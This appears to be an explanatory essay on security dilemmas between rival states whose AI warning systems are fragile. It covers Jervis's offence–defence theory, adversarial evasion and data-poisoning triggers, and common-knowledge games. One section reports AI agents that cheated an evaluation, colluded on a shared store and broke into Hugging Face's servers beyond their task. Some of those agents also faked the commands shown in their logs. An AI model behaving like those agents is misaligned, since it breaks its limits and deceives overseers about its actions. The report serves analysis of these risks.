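# Security dilemmas between states that know their AI systems are fragile

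## The security dilemma and the case of fragile military AI

In a security dilemma, steps a state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, so both may end up worse off. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since about 1950 to explain arms races and wars between states that wanted neither, and more recently they have applied it to military artificial intelligence (AI). One case arises when rival states know that their AI systems are fragile, meaning that the systems tend to fail under new conditions or deliberate attack even if they perform well in tests.

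In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, are each building an AI system that combines data from radars, satellites and other sensors to identify incoming attacks. In both states, engineers have found that their own system is unreliable, and their leaders believe them. Neither government knows whether the other has noticed its own system's flaws. A therefore has to guess whether B will wait until its system works or deploy it soon, perhaps because B thinks it already works or expects A to deploy first.

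Both systems use machine learning. Engineers supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers fit the examples, so engineers don't write out rules for telling a missile from a weather balloon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that in deep learning, which has dominated the field for at least a decade, more data and computing power have steadily improved performance.

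Deployment means using a system in real military operations. Deployed systems range from decision support, where the system sorts information or recommends an action and an officer decides, to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval. The warning systems of A and B start out as decision support, though either government could later connect its system directly to weapons. Early deployment, which A fears from B, means deploying a system before it meets its owner's testing standards.

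### How states that want only safety come to threaten each other

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, gave the dilemma its name. He began from anarchy, meaning groups living alongside each other with no higher authority over them. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure, prepare for the worst and gather power too. Since no group in such a world ever feels entirely safe, this buildup of power has no natural end.

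The English historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time. In his account, fear keeps each side from seeing that the other's intentions are peaceful, so war can come even if neither is especially wicked. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), Butterfield argued in a 1951 book that state leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming their mutual suspicion.

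Later work builds mostly on *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, in which the American political scientist Jervis (1978) examines when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He first contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States seldom have such harmless means of protection. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade or cut off its colonies. When Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese between the wars that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, he may well have been sincere, but the Japanese were worried about what the British navy could do.

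Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that illustrates the reasoning, using railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the lines would cancel each other out and Britain would have lost only money. The memorandum recommended building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

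A state that prefers mutual restraint may still expect its rival to break it. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters who stay together catch a stag and all eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one may still run, and one reason Jervis gives is that he might not understand the situation. The others know this, so they too have a reason to run. Similarly, A worries that B may not understand that its own warning system is fragile, and may deploy it in good faith.

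The dilemma also grows worse when governments fail to recognize it. A state that is sure of its own peaceful aims tends to assume that its rival is equally sure of them, and so takes any military build-up by the rival as proof of aggression. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors, and that any nation which felt threatened should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Acheson misjudged what another government believed about American intentions. A and B have the same kind of difficulty in judging what the other believes about whether their machines work.

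### Offence, defence and the four situations

Jervis argues that two variables determine how strong the security dilemma is. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attacking forces, states can probably avoid an arms race. In a crisis, if striking first brings a large gain, each side must fear that the other is about to strike.

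The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. Where they can, a state can make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe, and peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article in *World Politics*, concludes from Jervis's scheme that the danger can vary a good deal between places and periods even if anarchy stays constant.

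Combining the variables gives four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | The most dangerous case. States that want only safety have to behave like aggressors, and crises reward the first strike. Europe before 1914 came close to it. | The dilemma operates, but less strongly, because new arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from the rival's. Most periods of history fit best here. |
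| **Offensive and defensive postures differ visibly** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. Jervis offers only a hypothetical example, with missile submarines that have become easy to hunt. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away by buying them. |

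As Europe's leaders saw it before 1914, their situation was close to the most dangerous case in this scheme, since both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable lead. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis holds that Europe would have been in the safest case had its decision makers understood this.

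Jervis reaches the opposite conclusion about the 1950s, when nuclear forces included bombers and missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground. He thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had been aware of this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. A correct belief about military technology can therefore help or harm peace, depending on whether leaders learn that they can safely wait, as they would have in 1914, or that they perhaps cannot, as in the 1950s. It is not obvious which lesson applies to fragile AI, and most of what follows depends on the answer.

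An unreliable warning system can endanger another state even if it was acquired only for protection. If A's system reports an attack that is not taking place and A retaliates, B suffers. B therefore has a reason to fear A's system, and the reason grows as the system becomes less reliable. Jervis counts warning systems, like fortifications and hardened missile sites, as purely defensive because they do not make a first strike easier. That would put the systems of A and B in the safe half of the table, but it assumes that they work. Jervis does not discuss retaliation after a false alarm, a case that comes from adding fragility to his scheme.

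A second complication is that software that combines sensor data to detect incoming missiles may be similar to software that finds targets. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, the forces a state relies on to retaliate after an attack. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, because he expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. They add that even an unjustified worry of this kind could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

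### Deterrence failure and plain greed

Some wars result from failed deterrence rather than a security dilemma. Deterrence fails when a state that hopes to gain by force attacks because it doubts the other side's will or ability to resist. The outbreak of the Korean War seems to be an example. According to Jervis's *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Stalin authorised the North Korean invasion of 1950 only because he was convinced that the United States would not fight. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A clearer American threat might have stopped Stalin, but in a security dilemma a clearer threat tends to increase the fear that leads the rival to arm.

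A greedy state finds the existing order unacceptable and will accept great losses to change it. Nazi Germany, for example, risked its own survival. Reassuring such a state does harm. In the 1930s the British thought Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. Jervis judges that their policy, which was well designed for a peaceful Germany, helped to destroy Europe.

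Outside observers struggle to tell the cases apart because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Jervis therefore looks for evidence of motive in the archives. If a security dilemma is at work, they should show that each side deeply feared the other, believed its own conduct protected the status quo, and was kept from a settlement mainly by fear of exploitation. Even good archives may not settle the matter. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to increase pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he wanted that pressure to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up the East German regime, which looks much more defensive.

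Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up the chance to expand in exchange for safety, but technology, shifts in power or their own high demands for security make this exchange impossible, even if they understood each other's motives.

Real governments have mixed motives, but A and B are simplified to want only safety. Each would rather see both systems held back than both in service too soon. The simplification is useful because it rules out conquest as a motive. If a state rushed out its AI in the hope of conquering its neighbour, that hope would explain the rush, whatever the state thought its neighbour knew.

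### Uncertainty about AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) is an early account of the link between the two. It first argues that any new military technology leaves states unsure how a rival will use it and how powerful it will be. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what radar, mechanised artillery and aircraft could do, but none knew for certain how these technologies would be used in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would build more powerful missiles, and an arms race followed.

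Meserole argues that AI brings both uncertainties at once. Militaries are building it into tanks, aircraft and submarines, as well as command centres and logistics, so a rival cannot judge its effect by looking at one weapon. Nobody can say in advance which military will integrate AI best, or how swarms of unmanned submarines would affect naval warfare. AI's eventual power depends on algorithms, data and computing power, whose growth can be forecast fairly well in the short run but poorly in the long run. The uncertainty itself matters more to a strategist than the answers, because the prospect that a rival might use AI in some unexpected way is enough to make existing fears worse.

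He therefore suggests that militaries could run war games to think through novel tactics and show their new capabilities in public, as China's navy did when it tested a fleet of more than 50 drones. For the longer term, he considers full cooperation between the United States and China, full competition, and a mixture of export controls on selected technology and channels for sharing information. He chooses the mixture as the least bad option.

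All of this concerns the danger that a rival's AI will turn out better, or better used, than expected. Meserole does not consider how badly AI may work, or who knows how badly it works. Both questions affect how useful his remedies are. Foreign observers can learn something about tactics from a display of 50 drones, but little about how the drones behave when an opponent jams or deceives them, and nothing about whether the admirals in charge have asked. If B staged a successful public trial of its warning system, A might even conclude that B had been misled by its own test results.

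Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues describe AI systems as powerful but brittle in *Policy Roundtable*, a set of essays from around 2020. They warn that overconfident militaries may use these systems in situations too complex for them, and that the mere perception of an arms race could lead states to deploy unsafe systems. In one of the essays, the engineer Missy Cummings argues that AI capabilities are so hard to verify that a state might benefit from pretending to have them, while its rivals spend heavily to match something unachievable. Her examples of AI's limits are now old, but verification is still difficult. Rendall and colleagues observe in 2026 that AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. They fear that leaders who fail to recognise AI's limits will rely on its judgement in a crisis.

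The danger in these accounts comes largely from states that overrate their own AI or misjudge a rival's. A and B each see their own system accurately and lack only assurance that the other sees its own accurately too. In game theory terms, both governments know the systems are fragile, but this is not common knowledge between them.

If states A and B both know that their AI warning systems are fragile, both have reason to be cautious, since neither wants to depend on a system that may raise false alarms or miss a real attack. But A cannot count on B's caution without knowing what B knows, and B has the same problem with A. If A expects B to deploy regardless, A may decide that an unreliable system is better than none. The question is whether knowing about the fragility restrains them, or whether, as long as each doubts that the other knows, both may still deploy their systems early without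 trusting them.

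## How AI systems fail and what can be known about their flaws in advance

States A and B each know that their warning systems are fragile. A fragile system does well in tests but may still fail under new conditions or attack, so its owner has to decide how far to trust the test results. A system that does badly in tests is a lesser problem, since its owner can see that it is flawed and keep it out of service.

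Such systems fail in four main ways. They may encounter conditions unlike those in their training data, or inputs that someone has altered to cause errors. Someone may have corrupted the training data. And AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking one action after another, may go beyond their instructions.

### Conditions unlike the training data

A machine learning system is built around a model, a mathematical function containing anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020), a primer for policymakers, points out that training picks up whatever patterns the data contain, whether or not the designers want them. If all the missile launches in A's recordings happened to take place in clear weather, A's model might learn to treat a clear sky as evidence of a missile.

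*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the example of a model that recognises stop signs almost perfectly. The model has stored patterns of colour and shape that marked out stop signs in its training pictures, but it has no concept of a stop sign, so it may fail completely on pictures that differ from those even a little. A person who had never seen graffiti would still recognise a stop sign covered in it.

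*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that weapons have the same weakness. It describes a hypothetical weapon that is trained on many kinds of terrain but field-tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Engineers keep adjusting the weapon until it does well in those tests, and each adjustment fits it more closely to European conditions. It may then do badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Its owner may not notice the problem beforehand, because engineers often cannot tell why a model gives the answers it does. These examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often such failures happen in the field. Lohn gives a real but harmless example, in which Twitter's filter for misleading claims about COVID-19 flagged a message that advised people not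 to "give oxygen" to an idea about AI.

A warning system has this problem in an extreme form. A can record thousands of airliners, satellite launches and missile tests, but it has no recordings of a full-scale attack by B, because there has never been one. Its engineers have to simulate the attack, and the model learns any errors in the simulation. Conditions also change after deployment, so A's training data can go out of date, for example if B introduces a new missile.

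### Inputs altered to deceive

Researchers usually use the term evasion for attacks that alter an AI system's input so that it gives the wrong answer. The Belfer Center explains the idea with a story from before the Normandy landings, when the Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais and German analysts concluded from aerial photographs that an invasion force was gathering there. The inflatable tanks had to look real to a human eye, whereas changes that fool a model can be too small for anyone to notice.

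Lohn tried this on a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image recognition program labelled it a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence, a reasonable guess for a program with no category for universities. After a series of tiny changes that left the picture looking the same to a person, the program labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. The program was more confident in the worse answer, so an officer who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning.

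Evasion also works outside the laboratory. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent published a video in which it made a Tesla veer while the car was driving itself. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) describes how researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber defeated a Cylance antivirus product that same year. The product used machine learning to classify files as harmful or harmless. The researchers found that its model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they added these sequences to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84 per cent of them as harmless, often with high confidence. Cylance disputed the researchers' claim to have found a "universal bypass" and said it had fixed the flaw soon after hearing of it.

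An attacker who can keep trying needs much less skill. Hoffman cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, about a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the detector catches 500 in a row is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so the attacker has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Computer networks face repeated attempts all the time. Weapons and warning systems meet a real opponent less often, which protects them somewhat but gives their owners less experience to learn from.

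### Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can alter the training data controls part of what the model learns. Researchers call this data poisoning. Lohn gives the invented example of a manufacturer whose automatic ordering system learns from past demand. An enemy changes the records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, the system sends only half the usual amount of tank oil to Syria a month later. The enemy can then cause a shortage simply by ordering extra screws for Kazakhstan.

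Hoffman reports an experiment in which researchers tampered with one per cent of a malware detector's training data to make a particular set of file features act as a hidden trigger. The detector then misclassified malicious files containing the trigger as benign 97 per cent of the time.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose a trigger like this, because the model can behave normally until the trigger appears. Testers would have to include it by luck, and it may be something no human would find meaningful. The flaw may also come from outside the owner's laboratory. Developers often adapt a model that someone else has trained, and a trigger in the original can survive the adaptation. If A built its warning system this way, it would depend on the honesty and care of outside developers.

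The experiments show what is possible, but not how many systems in service carry hidden triggers. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop of specialists from industry, universities and government. It reports that attacks on AI systems had until then occurred mostly in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting such flaws. Successful poisonings would be hard to count anyway, because the victims would not know about them.

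### Agents that exceed their instructions

A warning system that misreads a radar signal gives its officers a wrong answer, but an AI agent can also act on its errors, because it has tools such as internet access or the ability to run programs. In July 2026, for example, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the break-in in detail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a third investigator to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

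OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions made clear that any other route would count as failure. METR cites an estimate that the specified route could not work for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets because of an unintended fault in the exercises. About 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

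Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, one of them used the store to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and assumed that a grader would read the record of each run and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to fool this grader, although as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had set up no such check.

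On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records that might reveal how the grader worked, which METR considers a more important motive than stealing answers. They got into the company's servers on 11 July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they wrote in their logged reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Many of the agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

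OpenAI had already seen warning signs. Agents gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June and caused an outage there on 4 July. The company investigated, worked on closing the hole, switched to a fresh copy of the store and approved new runs on 7 July. A day later agents were again leaving each other messages, and around 13 July they regained administrator access. The company had worked on the store but had not changed the agents' tendency to cheat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI called the episode a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means that a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

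Even the records of the incident were partly unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined, an agent had made it look as though it was running one command while it ran another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The records were so long that the investigators had to have other AI agents read most of them, and those agents made mistakes.

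None of this happened in a weapon or a warning system. The exercise asked agents to break into software, which made an attack more likely than in most kinds of work, and METR did not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. This limits what A and B can conclude from the case, but it should still worry them that a leading developer with full access to its own models, which knew of earlier trouble with them, did not foresee what they would do.

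### Why repairs often fail to hold

A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and sending out a new version. Musser and colleagues explain that a trained model's flaws instead generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training procedure. Removing one may mean retraining the model, which can be expensive and can make it worse at its ordinary work. Sometimes no repair is feasible. They expect owners to leave systems with known flaws in service and try to limit the damage. Lohn thinks these flaws are more like hardware flaws, which are notoriously hard to fix, than software flaws.

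Training a model to resist one deception can make it more vulnerable to another. The specialists Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot compare the existing defences to a game of whack-a-mole. Hoffman reports that Tramèr and others defeated 13 defences that had seemed effective against attackers who adapt their methods. No single method would have beaten them all, so the researchers had to tailor an attack to each. Even a defence that can be beaten may therefore make more work for an attacker, who has to study it first.

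Owners must also decide whether to keep updating their models. If A keeps training its model on fresh data, the model can adapt to new deceptions, but an enemy can try to poison the data. Freezing the model prevents further poisoning but also stops it from adapting. Cylance's quick fix suggests that owners can sometimes close a particular vulnerability, although the claim that the fix worked comes from Cylance itself, and other vulnerabilities may remain.

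A fragile model doesn't have to make the whole system fragile. Lohn considers a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car reads it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The car may still stop if its lasers detect crossing traffic, or if its designers have programmed it never to cross a blind junction at speed. Similarly, A could require both its radar and its satellites to detect an attack before the system raises an alarm. This protection would be weaker if both relied on models with similar training, because an input that fools one model often fools others built for the same task. Requiring more evidence would also make the system more likely to miss a real attack.

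### What inside knowledge is worth

Lohn could easily get the model to label a doctored picture of Healy Hall as a triceratops because he had an exact copy of the model. He likens this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. The picture would still have had a good chance of fooling image recognition programs he had no copy of, but getting them to label it as a triceratops in particular would have been harder. An attacker generally needs to know more about the target to cause a specific mistake.

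Specialists distinguish between "white box" attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, and "black box" attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing. Hoffman explains that with full knowledge, designing a deception is a fairly straightforward calculation. Without it, the attacker may have to build a substitute model, find an input that fools the substitute and hope that the real model shares the flaw. An attacker's knowledge can also fall between these extremes. Lohn notes that a few hundred or a few thousand observations of a model's inputs and outputs can be enough to learn how it works.

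Cylance sold its product openly, and the Skylight researchers worked from public information. But B cannot buy a copy of A's military warning system, and it seldom sees how the system responds to anything. B may therefore be confident that A's system has exploitable flaws, yet be unable to find any without espionage. This gives each state a reason to break into the other's networks.

A has full inside knowledge of its own system, but even a long run of successful tests supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose A simulates 3,000 attacks and the system detects every one. If the simulations were a fair sample of real attacks, A could be about 95 per cent confident that the system misses fewer than one in a thousand, because a system that missed exactly that many would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5 per cent of the time. But the simulations are not a fair sample, because B will choose its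 own attack and may choose one that A's engineers never thought of.

### Whether AI security could mature as cryptography did

The field may outgrow this stage. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Hoffman quotes, compared machine learning security to cryptography in the 1990s, when attacks came easily and researchers regularly broke new defences soon after publication. Cryptography then matured, and encryption is now one of the strongest parts of computer security. AI security has at least one similarly rigorous technique, differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much anyone can learn from a model about a single person in its training data. Lohn considers it promising, although it usually reduces performance somewhat. It protects only individual contributions to the data, so it would not stop a decoy from fooling A's radar.

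Nicholas Carlini, a leading expert on machine learning security, was more pessimistic. In a 2019 talk he compared the field to cryptography in the 1920s and said it lacked even the right measures for judging its progress. Cryptographers can also state fairly exactly what an attacker must be unable to do, such as read a message without the key, whereas with AI, Musser and colleagues observe, there is often deep uncertainty about what counts as an attack. For example, someone who wears sunglasses may confuse a facial recognition system without meaning to. It is hard to prove that a model will always get the right answer if nobody can define the right answer for every input.

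More recent work gives the hopeful comparison little support. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that brittleness was well documented, especially as systems become more advanced and take on more functions. They also found that weapons certification procedures offered little clarity on how to measure AI, which is close to Carlini's complaint six years earlier. *Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, still lists better evaluations among the things governments need. Neither work tracks whether models are getting harder to deceive, so both are compatible with steady progress against particular attacks. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle the matter either, since nobody had set out to deceive those agents, but it suggests that new capabilities bring new kinds of failure while researchers are still working on the old ones.

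If Schneier's comparison proved right, A could no longer infer from published research that B's system was fragile. A would have to find out whether B had adopted the better methods.

### General fragility and specific flaws

For now, A can make that inference. A competent research establishment could hardly miss general fragility, the published fact that AI systems of a certain kind can fail or be attacked. Lohn tells policymakers in a public primer that all machine learning models are susceptible to attack. A Chinese company carried out the demonstration on a Tesla, so the knowledge is not confined to one side. A researcher at the U.S. Army War College co-wrote the 2025 work on weapons. As recently as May 2026, FAS described the performance of the leading systems as "uneven and context-dependent".

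A specific flaw is a particular weakness in a particular system, and who knows about it can vary. As far as anyone can tell, nobody knew about the Cylance flaw at first. Skylight's researchers then learned of it before the company did, and once they told the company, an attacker could no longer count on surprise. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger knows about it from the start, while the owner may never find out. An owner can also discover a flaw in private tests and keep it secret.

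A can therefore infer from the general fragility of AI systems that B's warning system almost certainly has flaws, and that B's engineers have had every opportunity to learn that such systems do. But A still doesn't know what the flaws are, whether B has found them, or how B's leaders judge their own system. Those leaders could accept all the published research and still believe that their system, after years of testing, is the exception.

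## Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and doubt about what a rival knows

Suppose the leaders of A and B each accept that their own warning system is fragile. A's leaders still can't predict what B will do, because they don't know that B's leaders have accepted this about B's system. Philosophers and economists have studied such gaps in knowledge since the 1960s, and they have terms that describe exactly what knowledge A and B lack.

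### Levels of knowledge

Let F be the fact that the kind of warning system A and B are building is fragile. K_A(F) means that A knows F, and K_B(F) means that B knows F. If both hold, F is mutual knowledge, whatever each state thinks the other knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else has heard.

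Statements about knowledge can also be nested. K_A(K_B(F)) means that A knows that B knows F. F is common knowledge if both sides know F, both know that both know F, and so on without end. Each row of the table below includes everything in the rows above it.

| Level | Notation | What A may still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **First-order mutual knowledge** | K_A(F) and K_B(F) | Whether B knows that the systems are fragile. |
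| **Second-order mutual knowledge** | K_A(K_B(F)) and K_B(K_A(F)) | Whether B knows that A knows this about B. A may worry that B takes it for a government that thinks B trusts its system. |
| **Common knowledge** | Every such chain, however long | Nothing about who knows F. |

Between the last two rows lie third-order mutual knowledge, fourth-order and so on. The higher levels can affect what a government expects. Suppose A knows that B distrusts its own system, but thinks B may not know that A also distrusts its own. Then A may still expect B to deploy, because B may be preparing for a deployment by A.

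The two sides can be at different levels. If A's spies steal a memo in which B's engineers warn their leaders about F, and the leaders have written their agreement in the margin, A knows that B knows F, but B doesn't know that A has found this out.

In formal theories of knowledge, nobody can know something false. Governments are often wrong, so "belief" is usually the better word for them. A belief about another party's beliefs is called a higher-order belief. The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969, also worked with beliefs. He later called the term unfortunate because what people commonly "know" may be false.

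The standard theory also assumes that anyone who doesn't know something is aware of not knowing it. This doesn't fit engineers who have never imagined a certain kind of flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1998 proof that standard models cannot represent such unawareness, though theorists have since built other models that can. The assumption causes little error for F, since general fragility is a published fact, but it would cause more for a hidden trigger that B's engineers have never thought to look for.

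### Public events and private discoveries

A public announcement can change what people do even if it tells them only what they already know. In one example, three friends, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, are eating spareribs. Cathy and Jennifer have sauce on their faces, and none of the three can see their own face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face.

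Cathy and Jennifer each see a messy face, so both already knew what the cook told them. But Cathy thought her own face might be clean, in which case Jennifer would have been looking at two clean faces, so Cathy didn't know that Jennifer knew it. After the announcement, a diner who saw only clean faces would wipe her own at the first ring. Jennifer does nothing at the first ring, so Cathy realises that Jennifer sees a messy face, which must be Cathy's own. Jennifer reasons in the same way, and at the second ring they both wipe their faces.

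Private tests can't make F common knowledge between A and B. Even if engineers in each state found 20 ways to set off a false alarm, F would still be only mutual knowledge, because neither side sees the other's results. But suppose B demonstrates its warning system at a parade in front of A's ambassador, and the system reports an attack that isn't happening. Both governments know about the false alarm, and each knows that the other saw it and knows that they both did.

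Even so, the parade may not make F common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Lewis, explains that an event does this only if everyone involved perceives it and each knows that the others can draw the same conclusion from it. B's government may blame the false alarm on a careless technician, and A can't tell whether B's leaders believe this. The false alarm is then common knowledge, but the fragility of the system isn't. Published reports on the Hugging Face break-in have the same limitation. Both governments can read them, and each knows that the other can, but neither learns from them how the other judges its own radar software.

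### The coordinated attack

If A and B can't rely on a public event, they might send each other messages, but a well-known problem suggests that relying on messages is harder than it sounds. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) describes two divisions of an army camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions win if they attack together, but one that attacks alone suffers a catastrophic defeat, so neither general will attack without believing that the other will too. Because of thick fog, the generals can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp.

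The northern general sends word that he will attack at dawn. If the messenger gets through, the southern general knows the plan, but the northern general doesn't know that he knows. The southern general sends a confirmation, but he can't be sure that it arrived. If the northern general acknowledges the confirmation, he can't be sure that his acknowledgment arrived.

It seems that no number of messages can be enough. Suppose five were the smallest number that would be. The general who sends the fifth message can't tell whether it arrived. If it didn't, only four got through, which is too few, and the other general will stay in camp. The sender therefore has reason to stay in camp too, so five messages aren't enough. The same reasoning works for any other number.

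Computer scientists studied the two generals problem because separate machines also have to act together over unreliable connections. For states A and B, holding back corresponds to the generals' attack, because it benefits each only if both do it. In the argument, any doubt about the last message is enough to stop a general from attacking. Real decision makers accept some risk if the odds are good, so the argument is too crude to settle the case of A and B.

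### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein devised a similar problem, the electronic mail game, with definite odds and payoffs. Lederman uses a slightly later version. Two players, Row and Column, each choose between playing safe and taking a risk. A player who plays safe always gets 0. A coin toss decides whether the situation is good or bad. In the bad situation, anyone who takes the risk loses 2, whatever the other player does. In the good situation, both players gain 1 if they both take the risk, but a player who takes it alone loses 2.

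Only Row learns how the coin fell. If the situation is good, Row's computer automatically sends a message to Column's computer, which automatically replies. The computers keep replying to each other, but each message has the same small probability e of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

Imagine that Row's computer has sent a message and heard nothing back. Either the message got lost, which has probability e, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1−e) × e. The probability that Row's own message got lost is therefore

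e ÷ (e + (1−e)e) = 1/(2−e).

When no reply comes, the probability that the message was lost is always more than half, because a reply can be lost only if the message it answers got through.

If one message in ten gets lost, the game goes as follows:

1. Row's computer has sent nothing. Row knows the situation is bad and plays safe.
2. Column's computer has received nothing. The probability that the situation is bad is 10/11, and in that case Row plays safe. Even if Column were sure that Row would take the risk in the good situation, taking it herself would be worth −2 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11, or about −1.7. She plays safe.
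3. Row's computer has sent one message and received no reply. The probability that the message got lost is 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent, and in that case Column plays safe, as step 2 shows. At best, taking the risk is worth −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19, or about −0.6. Row plays safe.
4. Column's computer has received one message, replied, and heard nothing more. The probability that the reply got lost is again about 53 per cent, and in that case Row plays safe, as step 3 shows. So does Column.

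The same reasoning applies at every later step, so after any number of messages, taking the risk is worth at most −(1+e)/(2−e), which is less than zero. A more reliable connection doesn't change this. If only one message in 100 gets lost, the computers will exchange about 100 messages on average in the good situation, and the players will still play safe. They act as they would if the computers had exchanged no messages, even though each knows the situation is good, knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels.

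The result holds only if the loss from taking the risk alone is larger than the gain from taking it together, with the gain reduced slightly to allow for lost messages. If joint success were worth 3 instead of 1, Row could reasonably take the risk after one unanswered message, as long as he expected Column to take it whenever she had received a message. So when two states lack common knowledge, it matters a great deal how bad it would be for one of them to hold back alone.

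### Belief that is strong enough

Also in 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard than common knowledge, replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". A fact is common p-belief if each player believes it with at least that probability, believes with at least that probability that the other does too, and so on without end. If p is 0.9, for example, each player is at least 90 per cent confident at every level.

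In the game above, a player should take the risk if the chance that the other player will take it is more than two thirds, since the possible loss is twice the possible gain. Automatic replies never make a player that confident, because a player who has heard nothing back thinks it slightly less than 50 per cent likely that their last message arrived.

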